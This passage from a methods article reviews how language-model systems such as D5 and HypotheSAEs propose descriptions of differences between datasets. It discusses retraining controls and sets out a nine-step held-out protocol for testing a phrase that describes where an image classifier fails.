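Researchers who compare collections of text have dealt with the same problem. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) presented an early system, D3, in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. A version of GPT-3 reads a few samples from each collection and proposes descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then checks how often each description holds on a larger set of samples.

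On 54 classification tasks, a mid-sized GPT-3 model produced a description similar to the human one 7% of the time. Fine-tuning the model and adding the verifier raised this to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%. These figures don't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of fine-tuning.

The 2023 successor, D5, was tested more precisely, on pairs of artificial collections with a known difference. GPT-4 named the right difference in 27% of cases when a validator chose among its proposals, and in 8% when the proposal was picked at random. Checking proposals on more data helps, even when the checker is another language model.

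Zhong and colleagues also separated the data for D5, dividing each collection into an exploration half and a validation half and showing the system only the first. The system proposed 60 hypotheses for each direction of the comparison, had a language model judge how often each was true, and kept those with a p-value below 0.001. Across 675 problems, this produced 3,296 discoveries. The system tested up to 81,000 hypotheses, so chance alone would account for at most about 81 of these discoveries.

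These discoveries had passed a test only on the exploration half. Human judgements on the validation half were expensive, so Zhong and colleagues chose 21 discoveries that seemed relevant and likely to reach significance. Crowdworkers judged fewer than 200 held-out texts for each, for about $1,500 in total. Thirteen remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction with a false-discovery rate of 10%. This success rate is weak evidence about the other 3,275, because the researchers had picked promising cases.

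One of the 13 discoveries is about model errors. Zhong and colleagues compared two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that an informal tone was more common in one model's errors than in the other's. This difference looked much weaker in the held-out test, as did the other discoveries they present in detail.

| Discovery | Difference according to the model, exploration half | Difference according to people, validation half |
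|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Has an informal tone | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On average, the difference fell from 0.25 to 0.11. Both the texts and the judge changed, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much each contributed. But the p-values on the exploration half were as low as 10⁻⁷³, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the fall, and the language model's judgements probably explain most of it. For image methods, this suggests that a large new sample won't correct an exaggerated difference if the same model still decides which images fit the description.

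HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, reverses the order of proposing and testing. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. First, a sparse autoencoder turns each text into a list of feature activations. A statistical model then selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as whether a classifier makes an error. Finally, a language model describes each selected feature in words by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it.

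Because the features exist before the search begins, the number of tests is known. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that the autoencoder can learn its features from an outside collection, so that they do not come from the texts under study. It argues that a method that generates many hypotheses should be paired with statistical tests designed for that many.

Researchers still need to check each feature's name separately, because a feature may predict errors well but have a misleading name. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts, notes that once researchers identify a concept, they can label the data for it directly. It reports that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

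The 2026 paper extends the method so that it holds other variables constant while selecting features. A version for images would hold the class constant, so that a phrase like "electronics and appliances" would not score well just because those classes are hard to classify.

Repeatedly refining a description can produce false positives. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) uses one language-model agent to propose hypotheses and another to test them statistically. After each result, the first agent may add qualifiers or narrow its definitions. This is a sensible way to make a description more specific, and the agent's instructions include minimising false positives, but every revision is another test. If an agent can keep revising a description, say from "men" to "young men outdoors", until a version passes on the same data, the final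 p-value will be too low, and only a test on data not used for the revisions can correct it.

### Why better accuracy after retraining is weak evidence

Many papers support their descriptions by using them to repair the classifier, but Kim and colleagues' own control experiment shows the weakness of this approach. They retrained the CelebA hair-colour classifier with groups based on the keyword "man", then again with the meaningless keyword "face" added.

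| Keywords | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| man | 90.37% ± 0.32 | 93.02% ± 0.31 |
| man and face | 90.00% ± 0.96 | 93.15% ± 0.20 |

The results are practically the same. Kim and colleagues explain that a meaningless keyword splits the images more or less at random, which doesn't affect the training. This is reassuring if the goal is only a better classifier, but it makes it harder to tell whether a particular phrase is true, because another phrase may have produced the improvement. The gain does suggest that at least one keyword on the list is useful, since "face" alone should bring little improvement.

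A better experiment repeats the procedure with phrases that should not work. Kim and colleagues did this when they added keywords to the prompts of a CLIP classifier. On Waterbirds, keywords with positive scores raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 61.7%, while keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. The choice of keywords therefore mattered, although the comparison tests whole lists of keywords rather than each keyword separately.

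Experiments that add training data also need a control, because almost any additional images can help. HiBug2's repair experiment on bears used randomly chosen images as the control, and Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other tasks. They measured the results on a separate test set.

| Task | Original | Random images | Images from HiBug2's slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
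| Pose estimation | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Object detection | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

Random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained for bears but only 0.4 of the 3.2 gained for object detection, so the slices were much more useful for object detection. Even the object-detection result doesn't confirm a particular description. To test "distant, mostly hidden cars", a developer would have to retrain the model once with images of such cars and once with the same number of images of other cars, then compare accuracy on new images that fit the description.

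### A protocol for testing a phrase

The following steps work with any of the methods that propose descriptions. The developer needs a set of labelled images that the classifier was not trained on.

1. Split the images in half before running the method, and put the second half aside. Keep related images together, such as portraits of the same person or frames from the same video, since near-copies in both halves would defeat the purpose.

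2. Generate phrases from the first half only. Look at the images behind each phrase, correct obvious misreadings such as "cave", merge near-synonyms and choose about five phrases to test. A short list keeps the correction for many tests small.

3. Write down the test for each phrase before opening the second half. Specify what counts as a match, which images of the same class will serve as the comparison, how large a gap would matter in practice, and what result would count against the phrase. Lee and colleagues make a similar demand of explanations in general, that someone could in principle prove them wrong.

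4. Calculate how many images the test needs. If the second half has too few, collect more from another source or record the phrase as untested. Search for matching images without looking at the classifier's predictions, and check that the search doesn't return only clear, easy examples.

5. Decide which images match without using the model that proposed or ranked the phrase. People are the safest choice for a few hundred images, and they shouldn't know which ones the classifier got wrong. For larger sets, use a detector or another vision-language model and have people check a random sample of its answers.

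6. Measure accuracy on both groups and calculate a confidence interval for the gap. For example, if the classifier is right on 22 of 40 matching images and 172 of 200 others, the gap is 31 points, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 47. With five phrases, a Bonferroni correction calls for a 99% interval, which runs from about 10 to 52. If a gap of 10 points would justify action, this phrase passes.

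7. Test a broader and a narrower version of any phrase that passes, along with attributes that often accompany it. For "blond men", these might be "men", "young blond men" and "blond people with short hair". Count these comparisons as further tests.

8. If the repair depends on the cause, change only the named feature and compare each image with its altered version. Skip this step if the phrase will serve only as a warning about where the classifier fails.

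9. Report every phrase tested, including those that failed, with the number of images and the size of each gap. If a result suggests a better phrase, treat it as a new hypothesis and test it on images that nobody has used yet.
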